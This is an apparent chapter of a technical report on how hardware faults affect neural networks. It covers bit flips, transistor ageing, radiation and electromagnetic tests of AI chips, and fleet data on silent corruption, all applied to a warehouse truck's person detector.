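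Many networks in small devices, including the one in the truck, use 8-bit integers instead. In the usual format, the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32 and so on down to 1. The number 3 is 00000011, and flipping its top bit gives −128 + 3 = −125. *SANAI* (2026) gives the general rule that an error in bit *j*, counting from 0 at the bottom, changes the integer by 2^*j*. The top bit therefore causes the largest error, equal to half the format's range. The chip multiplies the integer by a scale factor to get the real weight. If the largest weight in the group is 0.5, then 3 stands for about 0.012 and −125 for about −0.49, which is badly wrong but no larger in magnitude than weights the network already contains.

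Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive the average damage. Suppose each bit of a *B*-bit integer weight flips independently with a small probability *p*. The expected squared error in a neuron's sum is then approximately:

*p* × (4^*B* − 1) ÷ 3 × (sum of the squared inputs)

The middle term is the sum of the squares of the bits' values. For 8 bits the sum is 21,845, and the top bit contributes 128², or 75 per cent of it. Bacellar and colleagues conclude that lower precision makes networks more resilient. That advantage is mainly over floating point, because the formula gives nearly the same error for 8-bit and 16-bit integers when both formats are scaled to the same largest weight.

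Integer networks have a weakness of their own in the scale factor, which is often a floating-point number shared by a whole layer. A bit flip in it can multiply every weight in the layer. In a layer of 100,000 8-bit weights with a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit offset, one bit in 20,000 belongs to the scale or offset. The truck's memory has a bit-flip rate of 80,000 FIT, so if every layer stored there were like this one, flips would hit these shared values at a rate of about 4 FIT before error correction.

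### How an error fades or spreads

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through an activation function. If an input is zero, an error in its weight has no effect. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the correct sum is 2 and a fault subtracts 10, ReLU outputs 0, so the error shrinks from 10 to 2. If the fault adds 10 instead, ReLU outputs 12 and the whole error passes to the next layer. Bacellar and colleagues therefore favour functions with an upper limit, such as the sigmoid, whose output never exceeds 1.

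Normalisation can pass an error in one value on to others, because it rescales a group of values by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a fault turns the 4 into 1,000, they become −0.580, −0.577, −0.575 and 1.73. The faulty value is no longer extreme, but the other three are now almost identical. In *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) injected errors into language models and found that components followed by normalisation were much less resilient than the rest. This effect of normalisation may explain their finding.

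Errors also build up with depth. Bacellar and colleagues model a network in which every layer multiplies the incoming error by a gain λ and adds some error. If each layer adds a squared error of 1, the total squared error after 20 layers is about 5 for a gain of 0.9, 20 for a gain of 1 and 211 for a gain of 1.1. Real layers do not share a single gain, but the model explains why similar networks can respond so differently to the same fault.

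The last step can hide whatever error remains. The truck brakes for scores above 0.5, so it still brakes for a person if a fault lowers the person's score from 0.8 to 0.6. Some networks have no such step. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a network that outputs distances and speeds directly, and noted that its final layers cannot mask errors from earlier ones.

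### Faults inside an accelerator

In 2017, Guanpeng Li's team studied transient faults in the buffers and arithmetic circuits of accelerators, using AlexNet and three other image classifiers (described in Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues, 2026, *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*). Newer work covers larger networks and simulates the chip more closely.

Tonetto and colleagues injected nearly 42 million faults into ten image classifiers that use 8-bit arithmetic, and counted a fault as critical if it changed the network's top answer. On average, 2.98 per cent of bit flips in software variables were critical, compared with 0.55 per cent of flips in the simulated accelerator. Software-only injection overstated the rate of critical faults about fivefold because it did not account for errors that the hardware masks. The ratio between the two rates ranged from 1.6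 for GoogLeNet to 11 for DeiT-T, a small vision transformer.

Software injection leaves out some of the worst faults, even though its estimates can err on the side of caution. In the accelerator that Tonetto and colleagues simulated, a control signal sets when each multiplier unit takes over the running total of the unit above it. If a fault switches this signal on in the middle of a calculation, the unit loses its own total and passes the signal to the unit below. The damage then spreads down the column in a pattern that a program never produces by flipping one bit in one weight.

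Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, measured which registers are most sensitive to bit flips in a similar 8-bit accelerator. They flipped a random register bit at a random clock tick and compared the classification with that of a fault-free run. The most sensitive register was the accumulator, which adds up the products. It is 32 bits wide, so one flip can change the total by as much as two billion, and it holds that total for many ticks. Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the classification. After the accumulator, the chip reduces the result to 8 bits, which removes small errors and limits large ones.

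At worst, about 25 per cent of accumulator flips caused a misclassification in a simple three-layer network that reads handwritten digits, and about 2.5 per cent did in LeNet, a small convolutional network doing the same task. The rate rose to 30 per cent when a slightly modified LeNet classified colour photographs. These percentages are far above the 0.55 per cent of Tonetto and colleagues because they describe the single most sensitive register, in much smaller networks. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the higher rate for photographs to narrower margins, since that version of LeNet was right only 70.8 per cent of the time without faults, against 98.6 per cent for digits. For the same reason, faults will most easily upset the truck's network when it only just detects someone, such as a person half hidden behind a pallet in poor light.

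The network is also only part of the safety function. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) connected a real vehicle computer to a driving simulator and flipped bits in its registers while it drove the simulated car. Flips did the least damage in the perception software, more in the planning software, and the most in the control software, because there they act directly on the vehicle. In the reference tests for the same set-up, the effect of dropping camera frames depended heavily on the manoeuvre. With 10 per cent of frames missing, the car followed another vehicle successfully in 94 per cent of runs but overtook successfully in only 55 per cent.

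The ranking suggests that engineers should inject faults into the ordinary software that turns the truck's score into a brake command, as well as into the network. Perception faults may still be harmful, since these tests did not include the longer-lasting flips in stored weights.

### Random flips in vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others. In *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers*, Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits throughout the weights of two small vision transformers (about 5.7 million weights each). They repeated each test 400 to 1,000 times and averaged the accuracy. Without protection, accuracy fell sharply even at one flip per 100 million bits, or fewer than six flips in the whole network. With ordinary error-correcting memory, accuracy stayed high up to one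 flip per 100,000 bits, or about 1,800 flips in the 32-bit version.

When each bit position was tested separately in the 16-bit version of one network, only flips in the top exponent bit did much harm. This makes the average hard to interpret. Five random flips in 32-bit weights have only a 15 per cent chance of hitting at least one top exponent bit, so a falling average probably combines many runs in which the network works normally with a few in which it is useless. If so, the average does not describe what would happen to a person in front of any one vehicle.

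The results do not apply to the truck, because its 8-bit weights have no exponent. They do mean an engineer who converts a network from integers to floating point needs to repeat the fault injection, even if accuracy without faults stays the same.

### Ageing transistors

Transistors switch more slowly as they age. If a calculation has not finished when the clock ticks, the chip stores whatever values its wires carry at that moment. The high-order bits are the most likely to be wrong, so the errors tend to be large.

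Sarmadi and colleagues simulated this at gate level for a complete network rather than a single multiplier. The network read handwritten digits, had four layers with 80 neurons in total, and required 1.3 million logic cells. They used transistor models calibrated against Intel's measurements and tested the network on 500 images. Their ageing scale runs from 0 per cent for a new chip to 100 per cent for the worst case. It is based on the share of time a transistor spends under electrical stress, so 30 per cent does not mean 30 per cent of the chip's life.

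At 0.8 volts, accuracy dropped by 30 per cent at an ageing level of 30 per cent, and by up to 70 per cent at a level of 35 per cent. At 0.6 volts, it dropped by 55 per cent at a level of 20 per cent. The decline is steep because timing errors occur in every layer and accumulate on the way to the output. Lowering a chip's voltage after it has been running at a higher one can also expose the effects of ageing within hours, which matters for devices that reduce their voltage to save power.

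Slowing the clock by less than 3 per cent at 0.8 volts kept accuracy stable until almost the end of the chip's life. The steep decline therefore applies to a chip with no spare time in its clock cycle. Designers normally leave some, but there is a danger that they trim it to gain speed. Ageing also undermines the assumption that failures are independent, because two identical accelerators in the same truck, with the same workload and temperature, would approach the steep decline at about the same time.

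### A gate-level study of a GPU

Tung and colleagues, from NVIDIA, Duke University and the University of Rochester, simulated permanent faults in a gate-level model of a production data-centre GPU. They wrote 63 short test programs, or micro-benchmarks. Each performs one operation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, with a particular number format and way of generating inputs. For each run they held one point in the logic at 0 or 1 (a stuck-at fault) and compared the output memory with that of a fault-free run. The simulations took over three million simulator hours in total.

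The roughly 25,000 silent corruptions that resulted contained about 24,000 wrong values each on average.

| Type of wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Infinity or "not a number" | 1.01% |
| Other wrong values | 48.31% |

These are shares of values rather than runs, so a few runs with very large outputs can dominate them. The zeros probably appear because the output memory starts out full of zeros, which stay there if a control fault stops part of the calculation. In a truck that reuses the same memory for every frame, such a fault might instead leave behind results from the previous frame, which could be harder to spot because they would look like a normal scene.

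Faults in the control logic often corrupted 20 to 75 per cent of the output of a multiprocessor, one of the units among which a GPU divides its work. Faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted less of the output, but these units take up most of the chip's area, so they account for most of the faults.

Fewer than 40 per cent of the other wrong values differed from the correct value by a single bit. Tung and colleagues contrast this with reports on ordinary processors, where 72 to 98 per cent of corruptions were single-bit flips. The lowest bits flipped most often and the exponent bits least often, probably because the circuits that calculate exponents are simpler. Wrong values also tended to recur at regular intervals in memory, such as every 4th, 8th or 16th position, because a GPU processes data in groups of 32.

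The study used stuck-at faults, the simplest model of a permanent defect, partly because commercial simulators generally do not support more accurate models. The researchers argue that most other local defects would spread through the same circuits, but accept that some could cause wider damage. Their GPU model had only two multiprocessors, far fewer than the real product has. They also discarded fault sites that a program's inputs could not reach, reducing 6,925 candidates to 1,507 in one example, so the results do not give the probability that a random defect causes silent corruption. None of the 63 programs was a neural network, so the study describes the errors that would enter a network's calculation but does not measure how often they would change its answer.

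### What single-flip studies leave out

Many studies of neural networks still inject single random bit flips. *RAPID-DNN* picks values at random and flips exactly one bit in each. *TreeFI* (2026) treats faults as single and independent, and excludes multi-bit and correlated errors. These are reasonable models of particle strikes on memory. Tung and colleagues studied permanent faults in logic, so their findings do not contradict these models. Single flips become a problem when an engineer also uses them to represent a worn accelerator.

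Simulating faults as single random bit flips overstates some kinds of damage and understates others. A random flip in a 32-bit number hits the exponent a quarter of the time, but the gate-level study found that exponent bits flip least often. Single flips therefore exaggerate how often a value becomes extremely large. They also corrupt only one value, while a real logic fault may corrupt thousands, setting many of them to zero in a regular pattern. Which error is larger depends on the network, so no simple factor can correct for both. Bacellar and colleagues note that their own formulas also assume independent flips, and that correlated faults would add terms and could make damage to a whole layer more likely.

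Tung and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the speed of software injection. A program would still alter numbers in the network's software, but it would draw the type of error, the number of flipped bits and their spacing from gate-level statistics for the relevant part of the chip. An engineer could use single bit flips for the truck's weight memory and these error patterns for its accelerator, if someone had measured the patterns for that type of chip.

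### Natural fault tolerance and the worst case

Much of the evidence supports the common view that AI applications are "inherently fault-tolerant", as Li and colleagues put it. Over 99 per cent of the accelerator faults that Tonetto and colleagues injected left the top answer unchanged, and most bits in a floating-point weight hardly matter. Li and colleagues add that designers need not plan for worst-case conditions, and they want chips to tolerate occasional timing errors to save power. But they also found that a few large errors in a sensitive component could severely degrade a language model.

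Average accuracy is the wrong measure for a safety function. Suppose the truck's test set has 10,000 images, 100 of which show a person in its path. A fault that makes the network miss all 100 people lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. Counting changes in the network's top answer is also a poor measure, because it treats confusing two breeds of dog as critical.

Averages can also hide how much the outcome varies between fault patterns. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* describes a small digit-reading network, trained to resist manipulated images, that was 98 per cent accurate without faults. When the researchers set a random 40 per cent of its weights to zero, its accuracy over five runs averaged 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. Because every run had the same number of faulty weights, much of the variation came from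 which weights were faulty.

Zhao and colleagues used a driving simulator to compare random faults with targeted ones in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They flipped two bits in its neural network while the car approached another vehicle. In some tests they picked the bits at random. In others they searched the 100 most influential weights for the bits that most disturbed the car's planned path. They also varied when they flipped the bits, and ran each test with targeted bits 400 times.

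| Bits flipped | Moment | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Two random sign bits | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Two chosen bits | Random | 31% | 68% | 80.5% |
| Two chosen bits | When most dangerous | 42.25% | 76% | 85.5% |

Flips in the wrong places usually caused a crash, even though the network looks almost immune to the same number of flips in the first two rows. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the random tests flipped only sign bits, while the search could also choose exponent bits, which do far more damage. Ordinary error-correcting memory would also repair two flips in separate memory words and detect two in the same word, so the experiment applies only to memory without that protection, or to flips that get past it. The experiment also did not test a person detector.

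How much the worst case matters depends on the cause of the fault. To calculate the hourly failure rate from random faults, engineers need the share of bit flips that would make the network miss a person, measured on images where someone is in the way. An attack should instead be judged by the most damaging combination of bits the attacker can reach. The two need different kinds of test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of random flips are dangerous, an engineer needs about 300 random injections with no missed person. Those injections would almost certainly not hit any one especially damaging bit among the truck's 800 million.

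## Radiation and electromagnetic tests on real AI chips

Simulation can only inject faults into the parts of a chip that someone has modelled, so researchers also test finished chips. They run a neural network on the chip in a particle beam, or next to a coil that emits electromagnetic pulses, and compare each output with the correct one. A beam test can also measure how often errors occur, which simulation can't do because the researcher decides when each fault happens.

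### From hours in a beam to a failure rate

Cosmic rays create neutrons in the atmosphere, and about 13 of these neutrons cross each square centimetre at sea level every hour. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues used this figure for tests at two facilities, one of them ChipIR in Britain, in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022). ChipIR's neutrons have a similar mix of energies to natural ones, but about 3.5 million cross each square centimetre every second. That is nearly a billion times the natural rate, so a minute in the beam equals about 1,840 years of exposure at sea level.

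Researchers divide the number of errors by the number of particles that crossed each square centimetre. The result is an area, which they call the cross-section. The chip behaves as if it contained a target of that size and every particle that hit the target caused an error. Multiplying the cross-section by the natural flow of neutrons gives errors per hour, and multiplying again by a billion gives FIT:

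cross-section (cm²) = errors ÷ particles per cm²

FIT at sea level = cross-section × 13 × 10⁹

*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (Nijsink, Endres Forlin et al., 2026) reports 492 bit flips in a 262,144-bit memory after exposure to 1.18 × 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre. Dividing the flips by the exposure gives a cross-section of 4.17 × 10⁻⁹ cm², or 54 FIT at sea level. At that rate the memory would average one bit flip every 2,100 years, compared with about one a minute in the beam. The rate is equivalent to about 200 FIT per megabit, twice the rate assumed for the warehouse truck.

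The conversion works only if each error comes from a single particle, as it nearly always would in nature. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues therefore kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs of the program. They also used automatic timers to restart the program or the whole computer when it hung, and did not count the recovery time as exposure.

If a test produces no errors, the true cross-section is below 3 divided by the number of particles per square centimetre, with 95 per cent confidence. To show that neutrons cause less than 1 FIT of dangerous errors in the truck's chip, an engineer would need the equivalent of 3 billion operating hours without a dangerous error. A fleet of 10,000 trucks would take 60 years to accumulate those hours, but ChipIR could deliver the equivalent neutron exposure in about three hours.

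### Vision transformers on Google's Coral chip

In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) tested six vision transformers on a two-watt accelerator that uses 8-bit integers, as the truck's network does. They put four chips in the ChipIR beam. Small computers outside the beam sent the chips images and compared each output with a fault-free one, so any difference must have come from the accelerator.

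The tests lasted 266 hours, which at ChipIR's intensity is equivalent to 258 billion hours of natural exposure, or about 29 million years. The paper mistakenly gives this as 258 billion years, and the facility's summary, *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing* (de Laune, 2025), repeats the error.

Silent errors were much more common than crashes, partly because the software that controls the chip ran outside the beam. In a truck, the main computer would be exposed to radiation too. The rate of silent errors varied widely between networks. ViT-16, the larger of two standard vision transformers, had 5.3 times the rate of ViT-8. ViT-8 in turn had 1.7 times the rate of a version that prepares the image with overlapping filters. Coelho and colleagues suggest that the overlap helps because neighbouring patches share some information, so part of it survives if one patch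 is corrupted.

They attribute most of the gap between ViT-8 and ViT-16 to the number of attention heads, the units that compare patches with one another. Doubling the size of a single head made little difference. But the number of heads can't be the whole explanation, because three networks of another design had eight heads each, like ViT-8, but about the same error rate as ViT-16.

Few errors changed the classification, and when one did, the correct class usually remained among the network's top five. To find out which errors mattered, Coelho and colleagues ran separate parts of ViT-8 and ViT-16 in the beam, recorded the corrupted results and fed them into the complete network. Most errors in the transformer layers were harmless. In the first step, which turns image patches into lists of numbers, about 15 per cent of errors changed the classification in ViT-8 and 20 per cent did in ViT-16.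 A designer could run this step twice with very little extra computation.

ViT-8 had a lower hardware error rate than ViT-16, but without faults it classified 93 per cent of images correctly, against 97 per cent for ViT-16. Those extra mistakes happen every day, while hardware errors happen once in many years, so a lower hardware error rate is not enough reason to choose ViT-8.

### Error correction on and off

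In earlier GPU tests, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues examined whether ECC protects object detection. They ran several networks on two older NVIDIA GPUs, the K40 and the V100. They targeted the processor rather than the main memory, so ECC here refers to protection of the processor's registers and caches. They counted an error as critical if the network missed an object, detected one that wasn't there or misclassified one.

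On the K40, ECC greatly reduced silent errors, but most of those it removed were harmless. The researchers' shorter conference paper, *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model* (2022), reports that with ECC, YOLOv1, an early object detector, had silent errors at 21 per cent of the rate without it. The share of silent errors that were critical rose from 8 to 61 per cent. An exposure that caused 100 silent errors without ECC, 8 of them critical, would therefore cause 21 with ECC, about 13 of them critical. For a second detector, Faster R-CNN, the same calculation gives 5 critical errors without ECC and about 3 with it. The longer paper reports that ECC made silent errors in YOLOv1 21 per cent *less* frequent, but critical errors would then have increased sixfold, so the conference figure is much more plausible.

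ECC helped so little because one neutron often corrupted many numbers by hitting a circuit that schedules or coordinates work. In a matrix multiplication, ECC removed most errors that affected a single number or a line of them, but it left the rectangular blocks of wrong numbers, which do more damage to a network. ECC also increased crashes by up to 30 per cent, since it stops the program when it finds two flipped bits, so some errors that would have been silent in the truck become stops.

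Saxena reported a better result for ECC in his 2021 NVIDIA talk. With ECC off in both main and on-chip memory, silent corruption apparently made up 29.9 per cent of outcomes in an object-detection test. The rest were harmless or "inclusion", a category he does not define in his slides. With ECC on in both, he saw no silent corruption.

The exposure Saxena reports, 2,000 years or 17.5 million hours, is too short to show that the error rate meets the ASIL D limit. Even if ECC had been on throughout, seeing no errors in that time would only show that the rate was below about 170 FIT, and ASIL D allows 10 FIT for the whole safety function. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues report more than 380,000 years of exposure, so they had far more opportunity to see rare errors.

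Newer hardware shows the same weakness outside protected memory. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, tested Google's Trillium data-centre accelerator in a proton beam to see whether it could work in orbit. ECC in the main memory flagged errors that it could not repair, with a cross-section of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ cm². Silent corruption had a cross-section of 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ cm² and came mainly from the logic and the on-chip memory. If sea-level neutrons affected the chip as readily as these protons, the silent corruption rate would be roughly 80 to 120 FIT, although not every corrupted output would be dangerous.

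### Errors that stay until a restart

Most particle strikes in these tests corrupted a single output. A few left the chip in a faulty state, which is far more serious than one bad output for a machine that processes 20 frames a second.

In *EdgeCortix SAKURA-I Machine-Learning, PCIe Accelerator SEE Proton Test*, NASA's Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues (2024) report 126 usable runs of the object detector YOLOv5 on a small accelerator card. In 67 runs the worst result was a brief change in the scores that left every object correctly identified, and in 33 the computer lost contact with the card. Four runs produced wrong detections, and in three of those the errors continued until someone restarted the machine. The network filled the images with random boxes, often with very high scores. Sending the card a fresh copy of the network did not clear these persistent errors.

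Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, recorded each output during a persistent error. Their accelerator, Tensil, classified pictures in blocks of 100, drawn from a set of ten, on a board that ran Linux and had no ECC in its main memory. The system stopped seven times and needed anything from a program restart to a power cycle to recover. Twice it kept running but gave wrong answers. In the longer case, the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten pictures showed a bird.

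Throughout the sequence, answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds and the program reported no error. The memory test and power readings taken around the sequence were also normal. The sequence ended only because the experiment reloaded the accelerator after every 100 pictures, so nobody knows how long it would have lasted. At the truck's frame rate, 39 wrong answers would take almost two seconds, longer than the 1.5 seconds the truck had to start braking in the earlier example.

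Memon and colleagues count the 39 answers as one event, because one fault probably caused them all. Two events are too few for a precise rate. The estimate for the wider of their two beams is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm², and the top of its 95 per cent range is about 30 times the bottom. Records of the answers survived for only 62 of the 92 blocks. The software stored only the winning class, so the test could not detect errors that changed the scores without changing the answer.

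All nine events happened under the wider beam, which covered the memory and other parts of the board as well as the main chip. The events may have come from radiation hitting those other parts, or from the board having already absorbed more radiation, since every wide-beam run came after the narrow-beam runs. The researchers say they cannot separate the two explanations.

### Electromagnetic pulses on an Intel accelerator

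A brief magnetic pulse from a small coil can induce currents inside a chip and flip bits or disrupt its timing. This method costs far less than beam time, and the researcher can choose where on the chip to cause the disturbance. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* applied it to a plug-in accelerator running three image classifiers. Each trial used one pulse and 512 images. The table gives the number of trials with each outcome, out of 256 per row.

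| Network | Pulse | Accuracy unchanged | Smaller change in accuracy | Collapse until reload | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | While running | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | While running | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | While running | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18 | While idle | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50 | While idle | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11 | While idle | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

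"Unchanged" means within one percentage point of normal. Between 18 and 31 per cent of pulses caused a collapse, after which the network got fewer than 5 per cent of images right. The device still returned answers and reported no error. Reloading the network restored normal accuracy every time, whereas the errors in NASA's test persisted.

Collapses were as common when the pulse arrived before the network started running (190 of 768 trials) as when it arrived while the network was running (188 of 768). The pulse must therefore have damaged something already stored on the device, such as weights, instructions or settings. A check run only when the truck loads its network would come too early to catch this damage.

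The researchers examined 22 collapses of ResNet-50 in detail. In 12, the network gave the same answer for every image. A person detector that failed this way could report "nobody there" constantly, which would be hard to distinguish from correct output for an empty aisle. In the other 10, the answers still varied, but they came from a smaller range of classes and were mostly wrong.

These percentages are not failure rates for a warehouse, because the researchers had first searched for a sensitive spot on the chip and a pulse that affected it. When they sent pulses to 2,750 random positions before the network ran, only three caused a clear collapse. They tested one device and did not run an equally long series without pulses to rule out other causes. However, a smaller test at another setting gave almost identical results on two days, which makes random drift in the equipment an unlikely explanation.

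### What beams add to simulation, and what they hide

A beam reaches every circuit in its path, including those the manufacturer has never described. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used their beam results to check four kinds of simulated fault in YOLOv3, a later version of the detector. A mixture of all four, including wrong values across a group of 32 parallel calculations, produced about the same share of critical errors as the beam. Single bit flips alone produced a share 3.5 times lower than the beam's with 16-bit numbers and 8.7 times lower with 32-bit numbers. Tung and colleagues also found that single-bit errors were a minority in their gate-level simulation, although they studied permanent faults.

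The close match is partly due to the test's design. The simulations used only images that had already produced critical errors in the beam, and gave each kind of fault the same number of trials, regardless of how often it occurs in nature. The result is probably compatible with the seemingly contrary finding of Tonetto and colleagues, whose software-only simulation overstated critical faults fivefold because it left out masking by the hardware. A software bit flip can be worse than a typical flip inside the hardware and still milder than a typical hardware error that reaches the software.

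A simulation can still be unrealistic when it uses a bit-flip rate measured in a beam. Nijsink and colleagues tested a spiking network, whose artificial neurons exchange brief pulses instead of continuous values, on reading handwritten digits. Its accuracy stayed near 82 per cent in runs of about 20 minutes, but fell suddenly and steeply in two of six runs lasting about four hours. In simulations that flipped bits in the network's memory at the measured rate, accuracy declined gradually, so the researchers suspect that faults elsewhere in the chip caused the sudden drops.

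If a single neutron caused each sudden drop, two drops under that much radiation would amount to only about 0.06 FIT at sea level. If the drops resulted from damage that built up over hours, this conversion does not apply, because four hours in the beam represent several hundred thousand years, during which any real machine would restart many times. The network also kept learning during these long runs. The researchers argue from their simulations that learning helps it recover from bit flips, but they had no beam time left to test this with long runs in which learning was turned off.

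Beam tests rarely reveal where an error began because, as Jonckers and colleagues point out, researchers can observe only a few signals inside a chip during irradiation. Memon and colleagues could not tell whether a corrupted weight, a stuck circuit or skipped instructions had caused the repeated "bird" outputs. Simulation can trace a fault step by step, but it is slow. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite an estimate of 480,000 hours to test one matrix multiplication at register-transfer level. Some researchers therefore combine the two methods. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* uses more than 70 hours of neutron tests and 600 hours of software simulation to study 12 networks on two GPU designs.

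Beam results are also specific to the chip and workload tested. With ECC on, 21 to 27 per cent of silent errors were critical for YOLOv3 on the V100, compared with 61 per cent for YOLOv1 on the K40. The truck's manufacturer would have to test its own chip with its own network, using images of people in the truck's path. Even that test would mainly cover transient faults and reveal little about worn circuits or the manufacturing defects that operators have found in data centres.

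## Failure records from large fleets of AI hardware

A beam test exposes a handful of chips for a few days, so it will probably miss a manufacturing defect that affects one chip in a thousand. Companies that run hundreds of thousands of chips around the clock find such defects, as well as loose connectors, firmware bugs and parts that break down after months of use.

### One chip in a thousand

Meta puts silent data corruption at about one device in a thousand. Its historical figure for soft errors, which are bit flips caused by cosmic rays and similar disturbances, is one in a million. The two figures measure different kinds of fault, so the gap between them does not show a thousandfold increase. A soft error can strike any chip and leaves it undamaged, whereas the newer kind of silent corruption usually comes from a defect that only some chips have.

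Meta does not say what period either figure covers. The soft-error figure presumably leaves out bit flips that error correction repaired. At the rate Nijsink and colleagues measured, a million of their small memories would together produce a flip about every 19 hours.

Google's experience is similar. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, while the industry expects 100 to 500 at most. About 1,000 chips per million silently corrupt data, and the rate ranges from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms.

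Meta attributes the rise to denser silicon in accelerators. Google's platforms, which span several chip generations, show no steady increase from old to new, although defects in the newest platforms have had less time to appear.

### From a share of chips to an hourly rate

A safety calculation uses failures per hour, so an engineer can't use the share of chips that are faulty without knowing how long they took to go bad. If one truck in a thousand acquires a chip that corrupts data, and that share builds up over five years of continuous running, chips go bad at a rate of 23 FIT. The rate is 114 FIT if the share builds up over one year, and about 1,370 FIT if it builds up over one month. Even with this rate, the engineer wouldn't know how often a bad chip gives a wrong answer.

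Mitra and colleagues ran test programs on processors already known to corrupt data and found a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking. For defective AI accelerators, they added checks to thousands of training jobs, covering 1 per cent of the running time, and found a median of 916,000, or one wrong output every six or seven weeks of continuous work.

Estimating the average rate across all chips requires the mean rate for the affected chips, but 916,000 FIT is the median, and a few very bad chips could make the mean much higher. If the mean were also 916,000 FIT, one affected chip in a thousand would give an average of 916 FIT per chip. If 1 per cent of wrong outputs made the truck miss a person, the dangerous rate would then be about 9 FIT, just within the 10 FIT limit for ASIL D.

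The average rate also doesn't match the rate of any individual truck. In a fleet of 10,000, about ten trucks would have a defective chip, each with a dangerous failure rate of about 9,000 FIT, nine times the upper limit for SIL 2. The rest would have no dangerous errors from this cause. The company would not know which trucks to withdraw.

One wrong output may do little harm, since a single spoiled frame delays the truck's braking by only 10 centimetres. But Mitra and colleagues found that defective chips tend to repeat their errors, though not on every run. If a defect causes errors only when a hot chip processes certain numbers, the truck could have a burst of errors in the same aisle every warm afternoon. A median rate does not distinguish such bursts from isolated errors.

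### How defects get past the factory

Chip makers test each chip by loading known patterns into its circuits and checking the output, and by running ordinary programs on it. They run both kinds of test at particular voltages, clock speeds and temperatures. Mitra and colleagues note that testing a chip for more than several minutes is often impractical.

A defect may appear only when the chip processes certain values. Two 32-bit numbers can form about 18 billion billion combinations, so testing a multiplier on all of them at a billion a second would take 585 years. Those tests would cover only one operation at one voltage and temperature. Testers therefore try a tiny sample, and a chip can pass and still fail on numbers that a customer's program uses every day.

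Other chips pass testing because they still work correctly at the time. Makers use burn-in, which runs chips hot and at high voltage, to expose weak ones, but some weak chips survive it and deteriorate later. Meta reports that a device may fail its computational checks only after months of use. Mitra and colleagues usually see these early-life failures well before the end of a chip's expected life, so they do not attribute them to the gradual ageing that Sarmadi and colleagues simulated. A constant failure rate, like those in the truck calculation, describes such chips poorly because their risk of failure changes with time in service.

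Google returns fewer than 10 per cent of its defective chips to the makers for diagnosis. The results were:

| Finding | Share of returned chips |
|---|---|
| Maker could not reproduce the fault | 36% |
| Chip failed a test that it had previously passed | 29% |
| Factory tests had missed the defect, and the maker has since added one that works | 18% |
| Factory tests had missed the defect, and the maker has no effective test yet | 10% |
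| Chip suffered damage on the way to the maker | 7% |

Google picks the chips that look most worth investigating, so these shares do not represent all defects. Some chips in the top row may have been sound, because engineers cannot always tell which chip in a group is at fault. Still, a "no fault found" report is weak evidence that a suspect computer is safe to put back in a truck.

### The Delta study and its revision

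The first version of *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of logs from 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. GPU memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware, measured by the average time between errors. Each node, a computer with several GPUs, was available 99.5 per cent of the time.

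One memory error lasted 17 days during the system's testing period. The GPU had failed to confine the error to the program using the faulty memory, and no monitoring was in place to prompt a timely reset. This is the most instructive case in the study for a safety function, because the hardware had detected the error. Detecting an error prevents harm only if something responds in time, which for the truck means within 1.5 seconds.

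The June 2025 revision leaves out the testing period and one of the GPU models. It covers 448 A100 GPUs over 895 days and 608 newer H100 GPUs over 146 days. It no longer includes the 17-day error or the claim that memory is 30 times more reliable.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical errors logged | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Average hours between critical errors, per node | 154 | 292 |
| Average hours between uncorrectable memory errors, per GPU | 283,271 | 88,768 |
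| Errors in the GPU's system processor | 3,857 | 3 |
| Node availability | 99.4% | 99.3% |

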